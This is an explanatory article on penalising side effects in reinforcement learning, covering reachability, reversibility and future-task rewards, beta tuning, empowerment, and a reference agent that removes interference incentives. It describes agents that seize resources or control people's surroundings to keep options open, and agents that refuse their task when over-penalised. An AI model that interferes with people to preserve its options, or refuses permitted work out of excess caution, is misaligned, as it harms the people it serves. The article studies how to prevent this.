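# Avoiding side effects by considering future tasks

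## What is a side effect, and why judge it by what can still be done?

A side effect is a change that an artificial agent makes to its surroundings that its current task does not need and that its principal may regret. The principal is the person or group the agent acts for, who may set it further tasks. Side effects are a standing problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. A designer writes the reward with one task in mind, and the agent gives no weight to anything the reward leaves out. One family of remedies measures the damage by what the agent could still achieve afterwards. It adds a second, auxiliary reward for keeping the principal's possible later tasks achievable.

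### The vase in the robot's path

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its way. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer and it earns nothing for leaving the vase intact. The designer can subtract reward for a broken vase, but the robot could also short out sockets or damage walls, and it may not be feasible to list every such thing in advance. An agent rewarded only for its task will cause a major disruption for even a tiny gain on that task. Amodei and colleagues also expected unplanned changes to be bad on average, since the present state of a room may already reflect what people want from it.

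*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes two real cases involving robot vacuum cleaners. One in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Another, in South Korea, locked onto the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. Both machines were doing their job, perhaps as well as their information allowed. The same survey sorts side effects by seven properties, including severity, reversibility and avoidability. Someone can repaint a marked wall, for example, but can't restore a broken vase. Some side effects can't be avoided without abandoning the task. If every road to the destination has puddles, a self-driving car can't get there without splashing someone.

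Designers usually respond by patching the reward each time the agent does something unwelcome. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) call this tedious in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, and it doesn't protect against damage that the designer did not foresee. They and others look for a general rule that an agent can apply in settings its designer has never seen.

The difficulty is related to an older one in logic, called the frame problem. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that chooses a strategy by inferring, in a formal language, that the strategy will achieve its goal. Such a program needs statements about both what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged. For example, if a red robot moves from A to B, a description of the move alone doesn't establish that the robot is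 still red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* (2004) describes the problem as the challenge of representing an action's effects without spelling out a large number of obvious non-effects.

The side effects problem also involves an endless list, in this case of things that the agent *should* leave alone. Logicians have largely dealt with their list, and the current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved". Their solutions only partly help here, because an agent may correctly predict that its next step will break the vase and still have no information about whether anybody minds.

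### States, policies and reachability

Most of the work on this question describes the agent's world as a Markov decision process. This is a model with five parts:

- a set of states, each a full description of the situation (where the robot stands, whether the vase is whole);
- a set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state once the agent takes a given action in a given state;
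- a reward function, which attaches a number to states, or to actions in states;
- a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses value for each step of delay.

At each step, the agent observes the state, acts, moves to a new state and receives a reward. The "Markov" assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value function gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state onward if it follows that policy, and the optimal value of a state is the highest that any policy attains. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps away has a present value of 0.9³, or about 0.73. One can also read γ as the probability that the process continues for another step, and Krakovna and colleagues rely on that reading.

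Reachability measures how surely and how soon an agent can get from one state to another. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as the optimal value of a task that pays 1 for arriving at *y* and nothing otherwise:

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

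Here π is a policy, *N* is the number of steps from *x* to *y*, and γ_r is a discount factor for reachability. With γ_r = 0.9 again, reachability is 0.73 if the best route has three steps and never fails. If that route fails permanently half the time and there is no better one, reachability is about 0.36, and if no route exists it is 0. When γ_r is 1, speed doesn't matter and reachability is the probability of ever arriving.

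The last term is the baseline policy, a default course of action, often doing nothing, that we compare the agent's effects against. The comparison separates changes the agent caused from events that would have happened anyway, such as clock hands moving or people eating lunch. But doing nothing can be harmful. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box.

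### Rewarding the way back

Researchers first encountered irreversible damage as a problem of exploration, because an agent that learns by trial and error may do something it cannot undo. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) pointed out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the agent can eventually recover from every mistake. This assumption fails for a robot helicopter, which cannot recover from a crash. Their method therefore allows only policies under which the agent, if recalled at a random moment, could return to its home state with at least a probability δ chosen by the user. Deciding whether any policy meets this condition is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows an efficient procedure for all cases, so Moldovan and Abbeel substituted a stricter condition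 that a computer can check efficiently.

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies together, one to attempt the task and one to return the robot to where it began. Before the robot carries out an action for the task, the program checks the reset policy's expected value after that action. If the value is below a threshold, the program blocks the action and the reset policy takes over. In a small gridworld, a chessboard-like test environment, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 percent without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task.

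The purpose in both cases was to avoid damage during training. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish this from the side effects problem, in which the reward function gives an agent more reward for harmful actions even after it has finished learning. But the same idea is easy to apply to side effects by giving the agent an auxiliary reward that rises with the reachability of the starting state. This reversibility reward works whenever the task has a harmless solution. For example, a robot that can walk round the vase keeps most of the auxiliary reward by doing so, but loses it if it breaks the vase.

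### Eggs and kitchens

Requiring the agent to always be able to return to its starting state causes problems when the task itself calls for something irreversible. The 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues gives the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Under a strict constraint, the agent might not make the omelette at all, however large the reward. The method of Eysenbach and colleagues excludes such tasks, since it assumes that the agent can reset from at least one of the states that earn full reward.

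A reward or penalty is more flexible than a constraint, because the value of the omelette can outweigh it, but it has a different fault. Suppose the agent pays a penalty of β(1 − *R*), where *R* is the reachability of the starting state from the present one and β is a weight that the designer sets. The penalty starts at zero. Once the agent breaks the first egg, no policy can make that egg whole again, so *R* falls to 0 and the penalty rises to its maximum, β. If the agent then burns down the kitchen, *R* stays at 0 and the penalty stays at β, so the agent's best policy includes the fire if it saves even one step of cooking.

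Choosing a larger β doesn't help, because it raises the penalty for making an omelette and the penalty for making an omelette while starting a fire by the same amount. If β is large enough, the agent stops cooking, and at any lower value the fire still adds no penalty. The penalty depends only on whether the agent can undo its effects, not on how much it has destroyed, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. This problem also appears in practice. In a gridworld where the agent must push a box aside to reach its goal, and can't fully undo the push whichever way it pushes, agents with this kind of reward pushed the box into a corner just as agents without it did.

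Amodei and colleagues considered measuring change by the distance between the present state and the original one, but saw that the result would depend on how the designer describes the world. A spinning fan is a constant feature of the room under one description and is always changing under another. Someone would still have to decide which differences count, which is the same problem as having to list the vases and sockets.

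### Later tasks as the measure

The solution Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020 starts from the idea that side effects matter because the principal may want something else done next in the same world. After the agent moves the box across the room, the next task starts from whatever state the agent left behind. If the vase is in pieces, the agent can get no reward on a later task such as putting flowers in it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore treat the current task as the first in a sequence whose later tasks are unknown, and shorten the sequence to two tasks for simplicity. This reduces the hard problem of defining side effects to the easier one of defining which tasks might come next. Their first answer is to treat every possible state of the world as an equally likely goal.

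This fixes the omelette case. Suppose, for illustration, that the principal might next set any of a hundred tasks in the kitchen, of which three need the egg intact and ninety need the kitchen standing. Breaking the egg rules out three tasks and burning the kitchen rules out ninety, so the fire is still penalized after the egg is broken. The reversibility reward is the extreme case in which the only later task is "put everything back as it was", so once that task is impossible, further damage is not penalized.

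A second reason to judge side effects by what can still be done is that designers make mistakes. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a factory robot whose reward contains a mistake. The designers correct it, but if the robot has already broken an expensive machine, the correction comes too late. The corrected goal is a kind of later task, and nobody can tell the robot at the outset what it will be. But large accidents tend to hinder many goals at once. For example, spilt paint hinders every goal that involves a clean floor, and a broken machine hinders the production of everything it could have made. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a broad range of goals will therefore often preserve its ability to pursue the correct one, without any information about which one that is.

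Saisubramanian and colleagues define negative side effects as undesired effects beyond the intended ones, which is accurate but doesn't explain how a machine should tell what people do not desire. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) instead defines a negative side effect as one that reduces the value still attainable under the true, unknown reward function. The two arguments support this definition, and a program can use it because an agent can estimate the lost value by averaging over many candidate reward functions.

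The definition gives little weight to harms that pass quickly and leave almost every later task as achievable as before. If a car drenches a pedestrian, for example, the pedestrian will dry off, so a measure of lost possibilities would barely count the harm. What the agent can still do may also differ from what people can still do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which is about agents that care for others, objects that methods of this kind protect futures that are "the agent's own options". The agent's options and people's options may be nearly the same for a household robot that takes all its orders from one person, but they differ once other people have plans of their own. An agent that maximises its own options may even take food from someone who is about to eat it, so that tasks involving the food stay possible.

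### How the idea developed

Amodei and colleagues (2016) listed side effects as one of five practical problems in AI safety and suggested, among other approaches, a penalty for changing the environment. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) published the box-pushing test and a set of similar ones in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In these environments the agent sees one reward, while the researchers grade it by a second, hidden function that also accounts for safety.

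In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability, which compares the current state with a baseline state and penalises the average loss of reachability over all states. Earlier methods had considered only the reachability of the starting state. With the new method, breaking a hundred vases brings a larger penalty than breaking one, because it puts more states out of reach. In 2019, Turner and colleagues introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), which replaces reachable states with a set of auxiliary goals and penalises any change, up or down, in how well the agent could pursue them. Randomly generated goals were enough to make the agent cautious. AUP includes relative reachability as a special case, and a revised version of the relative reachability paper adopted a baseline from AUP.

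Both penalties rested on intuition and on good results in gridworlds. The 2020 paper on future tasks aimed to derive an auxiliary reward from simple assumptions about what the principal might want next, and to define formally when such a reward leads an agent to interfere in other people's affairs. Two years later, Turner and colleagues added the delayed specification game, a model in which the agent must act while uncertain about the true reward function, until the principal reveals it. The best policy in this game balances the average reward available now against the ability to pursue a range of goals later, and the 2020 proposal is approximately a special case.

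*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalises AUP by allowing any scoring function in place of the auxiliary goals' values. It also adjusts the strength of the penalty during operation to guarantee a limit on the rate of violations. For agents built on language models, researchers have mostly studied unrequested changes by testing finished systems, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). One test replaces the agent's real tools with simulated ones to reveal risky actions without real consequences. The same paper cites Li (2026), who found that frontier agents repeated a write in 56 to 74 percent of episodes where the write request was still pending or had arrived twice.

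## How are possible future tasks turned into a reward?

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues represent the value of future tasks as a reward that the agent receives at every step, in addition to its reward for the current task. The basic version of their method has no baseline policy and scores each state by how reliably and how quickly the agent could reach other states from it.

### The formula

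When the agent is in state *s*, its auxiliary reward is

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s), \qquad V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *i* is a possible future task, which consists of reaching one particular state, the goal state *g_i*. Arriving there pays 1 and ends the task, and every other state pays 0.
- *F(i)* is the probability that task *i* comes next, which is 1 divided by the number of states when every state is an equally likely goal.
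- *N_i(s)* is the goal distance, the number of steps that the best policy for task *i* takes from *s* to *g_i*. It is a random number if the world involves chance.
- *V_i\*(s)* is the optimal value of task *i* from *s*, which is the reachability of *g_i* from *s*.
- *D(s)* is 1 if the current task ends in *s*, and 1 − γ if it does not.
- β is a weight that sets how much future tasks matter relative to the current one.

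When all tasks are equally likely, the sum is the average reachability of all states. Only future tasks need this simple form, and the current task can have any reward function.

The reversibility reward is the case in which *F* is 1 for the task of returning to the starting state and 0 for every other task. The uniform distribution also includes this task, so Krakovna and colleagues conclude that their reward penalizes every side effect that the reversibility reward does. This is true, but in a world with a million states this task has a weight of one in a million, so any substantial protection has to come from the other tasks.

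Nobody has to write a separate future task to protect each object, because a goal state describes the whole environment. If a robot is walking through a museum where each statue can be whole or broken, and every combination is a possible state, then any given statue is whole in half of the goal states. Breaking it makes all of those unreachable. One reviewer of Krakovna and colleagues' paper had objected that the robot would need a future task for each statue, whereas a reversibility reward covers them all at once.

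### The algorithm, step by step

The formula calls for an average over all possible tasks, which is too many to compute in most worlds. The procedure that Krakovna and colleagues describe estimates the average from a sample. At each time step *T* of the current task:

1. The program copies the agent's present state into a simulation.
2. It draws a task *i* at random from *F* and follows the best policy for that task in the simulation, up to a time limit.
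3. If the simulated agent reaches the goal, the program records the discounted reward. Otherwise it records 0.
4. It repeats the draw and the simulation a set number of times and averages the results.
5. It multiplies the average by β and by *D*, and adds the product to the reward for the current task.
6. If the current task has ended, the program stops. Otherwise the real agent takes its next action and the procedure starts again from the new state.

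Krakovna and colleagues used a sample of ten tasks in their experiments. The future tasks are hypothetical, and the agent never carries them out in the real environment.

The published listing returns γ^*t* for a goal reached at time *t*, counted from the start of the current task. To agree with the formula, the exponent has to be *t* − *T*, the number of steps since the simulation began. Otherwise the program discounts twice for the steps taken before the simulation, once in the simulation and once when it adds up the agent's rewards.

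Even with the best policy for every possible goal, specifying a reward is still hard, because knowing how to reach every state is different from knowing which state somebody wants. A navigation program can find a route to any address in the city, but the driver still has to enter one. Another reviewer had seen a circularity in assuming such policies while treating rewards as hard to specify. The objection is stronger when applied to computation, because finding the best route to every state takes so much of it in a large world that agents there have to rely on learned approximations.

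### Why D changes at the end of the task

The factor *D* follows from interpreting γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step. At each step before a terminal state, the task ends with probability 1 − γ and the next one begins from the agent's current state, so *D* is 1 − γ. Once the agent reaches a terminal state, the next task is certain to begin, so *D* is 1.

This choice also keeps the total in proportion. The agent's return discounts a reward at step *T* by γ^*T*, so over a task of *n* steps the weights on the states it visits are

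$$(1-\gamma) + \gamma(1-\gamma) + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}(1-\gamma) + \gamma^n = 1$$

For a four-step task with γ = 0.9, the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and 0.0729 for the states along the way, and 0.6561 for the final state. These weights sum to 1, so the total auxiliary reward is β times a weighted average of how well the agent could still do possible future tasks, and it cannot exceed β.

If *D* were instead 1 at every step, an agent that stood still in a good state would collect the full auxiliary reward each time. With γ = 0.9, its discounted total would approach ten times that reward, giving it a reason never to finish its task. With *D* = 1 − γ, standing still forever in a state earns exactly as much auxiliary reward as ending the task there at once.

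Setting *D* to 0 before the end would create a different problem, because temporary damage would not be penalized. A robot that blocks a fire exit with furniture and clears it before finishing would lose no reward, although somebody might have interrupted it halfway. As γ approaches 1, interruption becomes less likely and the earlier states count for less. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) writes out the case of γ = 1, where only the task's final state counts.

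### Ten goals and a vase

A small example shows how the reward can change an agent's route. Suppose γ = 0.9 and completing a task gives a reward of 1. There are ten equally likely goal states, five with the vase intact and five with it broken.

The short route to the goal has two steps and breaks the vase. Afterwards the agent can reach only the five broken-vase states, at distances of 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2 steps. Their values are 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.81, which add up to 4.42. The five states it can't reach are worth 0, so the average over all ten is 0.442.

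The long route has four steps and goes around the vase. Now the five intact-vase states are at distances of 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2, and contribute 4.42. The agent can still reach the five broken-vase states by going back and breaking the vase. If we assume each of these is three steps away, they contribute 5 × 0.729, or 3.645, and the average over all ten states is 0.8065.

| | Short route | Long route |
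|---|---|---|
| Steps | 2 | 4 |
| Vase at the end | broken | intact |
| Discounted task reward | 0.81 | 0.6561 |
| Average value of future tasks | 0.442 | 0.8065 |
| Total, with auxiliary reward only at the end | 0.81 × (1 + 0.442β) | 0.6561 × (1 + 0.8065β) |

With β = 0, the agent takes the short route. It still does at β = 0.5, where the short route totals 0.989 and the route around the vase totals 0.921. The totals are equal when β is about 0.90, and above that value the agent walks around the vase.

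The table leaves out the smaller rewards along the way. To include them, suppose the vase breaks on the first step of the short route, and every state has an average of 0.8065 while the vase is intact and 0.442 once it is broken. The short route then brings 0.81 + 0.478β and the long route 0.6561 + 0.8065β, so the agent avoids breaking the vase once β exceeds about 0.47. The threshold falls because the agent now collects auxiliary reward throughout the long route instead of only at the end.

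The agent prefers the long route only because an intact vase can be broken but a broken one can't be repaired. The calculation doesn't treat an intact vase as better, and the agent also gets credit for being able to reach the broken-vase states. If the agent could glue the vase together and reach each intact-vase state in three steps, both routes would leave an average of 0.8065, and the agent would take the short one and leave the vase broken.

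### Are single goal states enough?

Real tasks rarely require the world to be in one exact state, and a reviewer questioned whether the proofs would still hold for richer rewards. Krakovna and colleagues reply in the paper that complex tasks can often be split into simple ones. For example, if the agent avoids breaking either of two vases, it can also do a task that needs both.

The argument works well for tasks that combine several conditions. Each goal state describes the whole environment, so the goals already include the states in which both vases stand on the table. Tasks of unequal importance are not a serious difficulty either, because a task worth 5 has the same effect on the sum as a task worth 1 with five times the probability. A designer can therefore express importance through *F*.

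The decomposition is less exact for a task that gives reward at several places. Suppose a robot has to deliver one parcel three steps to the left and another three steps to the right. As separate tasks, each delivery has a value of 0.729, for a total of 1.458. But a single robot can only make one delivery after three steps and the other after nine, so the combined task has a value of about 1.116. Adding the separate values overestimates what the robot can achieve, because it assumes the robot can go both ways at once. The sum still falls if either delivery becomes impossible, which is what matters for avoiding side effects.

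Most everyday tasks can also be completed by reaching any of a vast number of states. Somebody who wants a clean room, for example, doesn't mind where the last few specks of dust lie. Under the uniform distribution, each of these states is a separate goal, so the agent gets reward for being able to control where the dust lies, and may give up reward on its real task to keep that control.

Some tasks are conditions on the agent's whole path rather than on its final state. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give the examples "never enter the room" and "eat an apple after finishing the coffee". Two paths can end in the same state although only one of them satisfies the condition. Such tasks can become goal states if each state also records everything that has happened so far. But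 this would damage the future task reward, because every step adds to the record and the agent can never return to an earlier state. The value of returning to the start would drop to 0 with the agent's first move.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define a goal as a set of acceptable paths. They replace the goal distance with the first moment when the path so far guarantees success. For "reach the kitchen" this is the moment of arrival, and for "never enter the room" it is the end of the period. The value of a goal is then the expected discount at that moment, counting failure as 0. This has the same form as *V_i\**. The future task reward could be extended to such goals, but someone would have to choose which sets of paths count as tasks, which isn't necessary when every state is treated as a goal.

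### Choosing β

The agent breaks the vase if β is too small and may not do its task at all if β is too large. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight settings of β between 0.3 and 1,000 and kept the highest one at which the agent still completed its current task, as measured by earning the full task reward. For agents that used a neural network to approximate the values, 90 percent of the full reward was enough.

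Alamdari and colleagues describe a similar weight in their own method as a "budget", the amount of reward the agent will give up to keep something possible. In one of their gridworlds, an agent collects a package from a locked mail room and then has to put the key down in one of three places. The agent loses 1 point per step. Five others may need the key later, and the agent receives an extra reward equal to the weight times the fraction of them who can get to it. With a weight of 1, the agent left the key in the nearest room, which only two of the five could enter. With a weight of 5, it chose a room that four could enter, and with a weight of 25, it walked to a distant common area that all five could use. At a weight of 25, making the key available to the fifth person added 5 points, so the agent would take up to five extra steps to do it.

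In the vase example, β has no upper limit. An agent that does nothing keeps all its future tasks possible, but it gains no more from them than an agent that takes the long route, and it misses the task reward. β has an upper limit only when the task itself requires using something up.

### The agent that saves its eggs

A reviewer worried about that case, suspecting that the agent would never cook breakfast because it might need the eggs for a cake later. Almost any resource could be useful for something, so the agent might fall into "analysis paralysis" and do nothing.

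This does happen when β is high enough, and the rule for choosing β is meant to prevent it. In the kitchen with a hundred possible later tasks, suppose that each achievable task is worth 1 regardless of distance, and that the omelette is also worth 1. Breaking the egg rules out three of the hundred tasks and lowers the reward by 0.03β, so the agent cooks as long as β is below about 33. Suppose also that setting the kitchen on fire would save one step, worth roughly 0.1. The fire rules out at least 87 further tasks, so the agent avoids it once β exceeds about 0.11. If β is between 0.11 and 33, the agent makes the omelette without setting the kitchen on fire. Of the eight values that Krakovna and colleagues tried, their rule would select 30.

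More generally, let *v* be the reward for doing the task carefully and *A* the loss of future-task value that the task makes unavoidable. Let *c* be the extra reward for doing it carelessly and *B* the further loss that the carelessness causes. The agent does the task, and does it carefully, if

$$\frac{c}{B} < \beta < \frac{v}{A}$$

A suitable β therefore exists whenever the left side is smaller than the right. This usually holds if the task rules out few future goals and carelessness would rule out many, but it can fail for ordinary tasks. Suppose that every complete state is an equally likely goal, and that a state records whether each egg is whole or broken and whether the kitchen is standing. Each irreversible change then halves the number of goals still within reach. For an omelette with one egg, *A* is 1/2 and *B*, the further loss from the fire, is 1/4, so β must lie between 0.4 and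 2. With three eggs, cooking leaves only an eighth of the goals within reach, so *A* rises to 7/8 and *B* falls to 1/16. Now β would have to be above 1.6 to prevent the fire and below 1.14 to permit the omelette, so no value works.

This is a milder form of the reversibility reward's fault, which is to ignore any loss after the first irreversible step. Here each further loss counts only half as much as the one before. The result also depends on how the designer describes the eggs. If the state records only the number of whole eggs, breaking three leaves a quarter of the goals reachable instead of an eighth, and values of β between 0.8 and 1.33 work again.

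The highest workable β leaves the agent close to refusing the task. At β = 30, the penalty for the egg is 0.9 and the reward for the omelette is 1. If the reward for the next customer's omelette is only 0.8, the agent won't cook it. The designer would have to repeat the search for β for each task, in a simulator or somewhere else where failed attempts do no harm. According to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, a fixed penalty can keep an agent within limits if the agent's own values are bounded and the penalty is large enough. A β chosen for one task may be too small for a later task with a much larger reward.

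### How the measure differs from empowerment

Empowerment is an older measure of how much an agent could do. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would say is better to own than not, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's next *n* actions can transmit to its own later observations. If nothing happens by chance, this is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. In a 10 by 10 maze that Salge and colleagues show, empowerment over five steps ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which corresponds to between 11 and about 46 reachable squares.

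The two measures often agree. In the vase example, an agent looking three steps ahead has an empowerment of log₂ 10 (3.32 bits) after the long route and log₂ 5 (2.32 bits) after the short one, so maximizing empowerment would also protect the vase. In the three-egg omelette example, the logarithm has an advantage over the average. Each change that halves the number of reachable states lowers empowerment by one bit, regardless of how many such changes came before, so the fire lowers it as much after three broken eggs as after none.

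But empowerment depends on how many states the agent can reach, not which ones. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a conveyor belt carrying a dish of sushi. If the agent replaces the sushi with a vase, the sushi is saved and the vase is lost, but the number of reachable states may stay the same. A penalty for reducing empowerment would then be zero.

The basic future task reward has the same weakness when all goals are equally likely. If one goal becomes unreachable and another becomes reachable at the same distance, the average doesn't change. But unlike the logarithm of a total, the future task reward has a separate term for each goal. A designer can therefore give some goals more weight, or compare each term with the matching term for a baseline state, so that a gain on one goal doesn't cancel a loss on another.

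Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which the difference is large. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and a robot decides which of the person's controls work. It can enable either seven switches that don't affect any of the goals or the controls that lead to the goals. The switches give the person 9 bits of empowerment but no chance of reaching any goal. The useful controls give only about 3.7 bits but let the person reach every goal with certainty. A robot that maximized empowerment would therefore choose the switches. A reward based on attainable goals avoids this mistake as long as the list of goals leaves the switches out, but under a uniform distribution over complete states, every pattern of switches is a goal too.

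## Why would the agent interfere with others, and what prevents it?

The basic future task reward depends on which states the agent can still reach, regardless of who put the others out of reach. If a person eats a sandwich, every future task that involves the sandwich becomes impossible, and the agent loses as much auxiliary reward as if it had thrown the sandwich away itself. The agent therefore has an incentive to take the sandwich before the person can eat it. Victoria Krakovna, the lead author of the future task paper, gave this example in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP.

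The agent has the same motive to stop people from burning fuel, cutting down trees or writing on blank paper, because each of these acts makes some states unreachable. It also protects more future tasks by keeping everyone out of the kitchen than by saving a single sandwich. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, passed on a warning from Krakovna that an agent with this motive may try to control its surroundings to keep them stable and prevent people from eliminating options. Rewards for empowerment and rewards for keeping the starting state reachable have the same fault.

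### Testing a reward by removing the task

The 2018 paper on relative reachability described interference only through examples. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues defined it as a departure from the baseline policy for any purpose other than the current task. To test whether an auxiliary reward encourages this, they set the task reward to 0 in every state and left everything else unchanged. The agent then had no task, so only the auxiliary reward could give it a reason to act.

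The no-reward value of a policy π is the total discounted auxiliary reward that the agent can expect in this modified world:

$$W_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{T=0}^{\infty}\gamma^T\, r_{\text{aux}}(s_T)\right]$$

Here *s*₀ is the starting state and *s_T* is the agent's state after *T* steps. If π′ is the baseline policy, the auxiliary reward creates an interference incentive when some other policy π_int does better:

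$$W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

If the baseline policy is to do nothing, the definition implies that an agent without a task should have no reason to act. The definition depends on the baseline, so the same auxiliary reward can pass the test with one baseline policy and fail it with another.

### A world with two states

The smallest example in the paper has two states, *x*₀ and *x*₁, and two actions. Action *a* moves the agent from *x*₀ to *x*₁, action *b* keeps it in *x*₀, and no action leads back. We can think of *x*₀ as the sandwich on the plate and *x*₁ as the empty plate, so *a* lets the person eat and *b* stops them. The baseline policy always takes *a*.

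There are two possible future tasks. Task 0 is to reach *x*₀ and task 1 is to reach *x*₁. In *x*₀, task 0 has a value of 1 because the agent is already there, and task 1 has a value of γ because it takes one step. In *x*₁, task 1 has a value of 1 and task 0 has a value of 0.

Both policies start in *x*₀, so they bring the same reward at step 0. From step 1 on, an agent that stops the person receives (1 − γ)β[*F*(0) + γ*F*(1)] at each step, and an agent that lets the person eat receives (1 − γ)β*F*(1). Adding up the discounted rewards gives

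$$W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(x_0) = r_{\text{aux}}(x_0) + \gamma\beta\,[F(0) + \gamma F(1)]$$

$$W_{\pi'}(x_0) = r_{\text{aux}}(x_0) + \gamma\beta\, F(1)$$

The first total is larger whenever

$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(1)$$

Stopping the person keeps task 0 possible but leaves the agent one step further from task 1. With γ = 0.9, that extra step reduces task 1's value by a tenth, so task 1 must be at least ten times as likely as task 0 to remove the incentive to interfere. If the two tasks are equally likely and β is 1, stopping the person yields 0.95 and letting them eat yields 0.545.

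Under a uniform distribution, *F*(0) equals *F*(1) and the condition becomes 1 > 1 − γ, which always holds. The incentive grows as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.99, it disappears only if task 1 is at least a hundred times as likely as task 0. A designer could choose such an *F*, but would need to know in advance everything that other people will use up.

### The reference agent

The remedy that Krakovna and colleagues propose is to give the agent credit only for future tasks that would also have been achievable by default. To find out which these are, the program simulates a second agent, called the reference agent, that has followed the baseline policy since the start of the task. Their Algorithm 2 works as follows at each time step *T*:

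1. The program takes the state that the baseline policy reaches from *s*₀ after *T* steps. This is the initial baseline, *s′_T*.
2. It draws a future task *i* from *F*.
3. It simulates two agents that both follow the best policy for task *i*. One starts from the real agent's present state, *s_T*, and the reference agent starts from *s′_T*.
4. If one of them reaches the goal state first, it waits there for the other.
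5. When both have arrived, the program records the discounted reward. If the time limit passes first, it records 0.
6. The program averages over several draws and multiplies by β and *D*, as in the basic version.

Suppose the agent needs *n* steps to reach the goal and the reference agent needs *n′*. Both are there after max(*n*, *n′*) steps, so the task has a value of γ^max(*n*, *n′*). Where the number of steps depends on chance, the value is the expected discount:

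$$V_i^*(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\right]$$

Proposition 1 in the paper shows that this formula is consistent from one step to the next. If the agent acts optimally, the value of a pair of states must equal γ times the expected value of the next pair. While both agents are on their way, each step brings them both one step closer, so the larger of the two distances falls by 1, and the factor γ accounts for that step. If one agent is already waiting at the goal, the larger distance is the other agent's, and it also falls by 1. Once both have arrived, the value is 1.

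In a deterministic world, where nothing happens by chance, the formula becomes simpler. Since γ is less than 1, a larger exponent gives a smaller number, and

$$\gamma^{\max(n,n')} = \min(\gamma^n,\gamma^{n'}) = \min\left(V_i^*(s),\,V_i^*(s')\right)$$

The agent therefore receives the smaller of the value it could achieve itself and the value it could have achieved by default. If the person would have eaten the sandwich anyway, the reference agent can't complete any task that needs the sandwich, so these tasks are worth 0 to the agent even if it is holding the sandwich. But if the agent breaks a vase that would otherwise have stayed whole, its own value for the vase tasks drops to 0, and it loses reward as before.

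In the two-state world, the reference agent is in *x*₁ from step 1 on. If the agent stops the person, it now gets nothing for task 0 and still gets only γ for task 1, because that task is one step away. With γ = 0.9, β = 1 and equally likely tasks, its total for stopping the person falls from 0.95 to 0.5. The total for letting the person eat remains 0.545, so the agent no longer has a reason to interfere.

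### The same incentives as relative reachability

The relative reachability penalty that Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018 counts losses compared with the baseline state, but not gains. For a single goal in a deterministic world, it is

$$\max(\gamma^{n'}-\gamma^n,\,0) = \gamma^{n'} - \min(\gamma^n,\gamma^{n'})$$

The last term is the value of the same goal under the new future task reward, so the reward equals γ^*n′* minus the penalty. Suppose γ is 0.9, the reference agent is two steps from a goal, and the agent is four steps away. The future task reward is 0.9⁴, or 0.6561, and the relative reachability penalty is 0.81 − 0.6561, or 0.1539. If the agent moves to within one step of the goal, the penalty is 0 and the reward is 0.81, since the agent earns nothing extra for being closer than the reference agent.

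At any given time step, the agent can't change γ^*n′*, because the initial baseline depends only on the starting state, the baseline policy and the number of steps that have passed. The agent can therefore raise the reward only by lowering the penalty, so the two methods give it the same incentives at that step if they use the same baseline and all goals are equally likely.

Krakovna told AXRP that she found this result reassuring because the 2018 formula had been "a bit ad hoc" and the new one follows from assumptions about future tasks. But the rewards in the two papers aren't identical. The 2018 method applies the full penalty at every step, without the factor *D*, and its recommended baseline changes after each action. The two formulas also differ when outcomes are random, because the expected value of the smaller of two numbers can be lower than the smaller of their expected values.

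### Why following the baseline is then optimal

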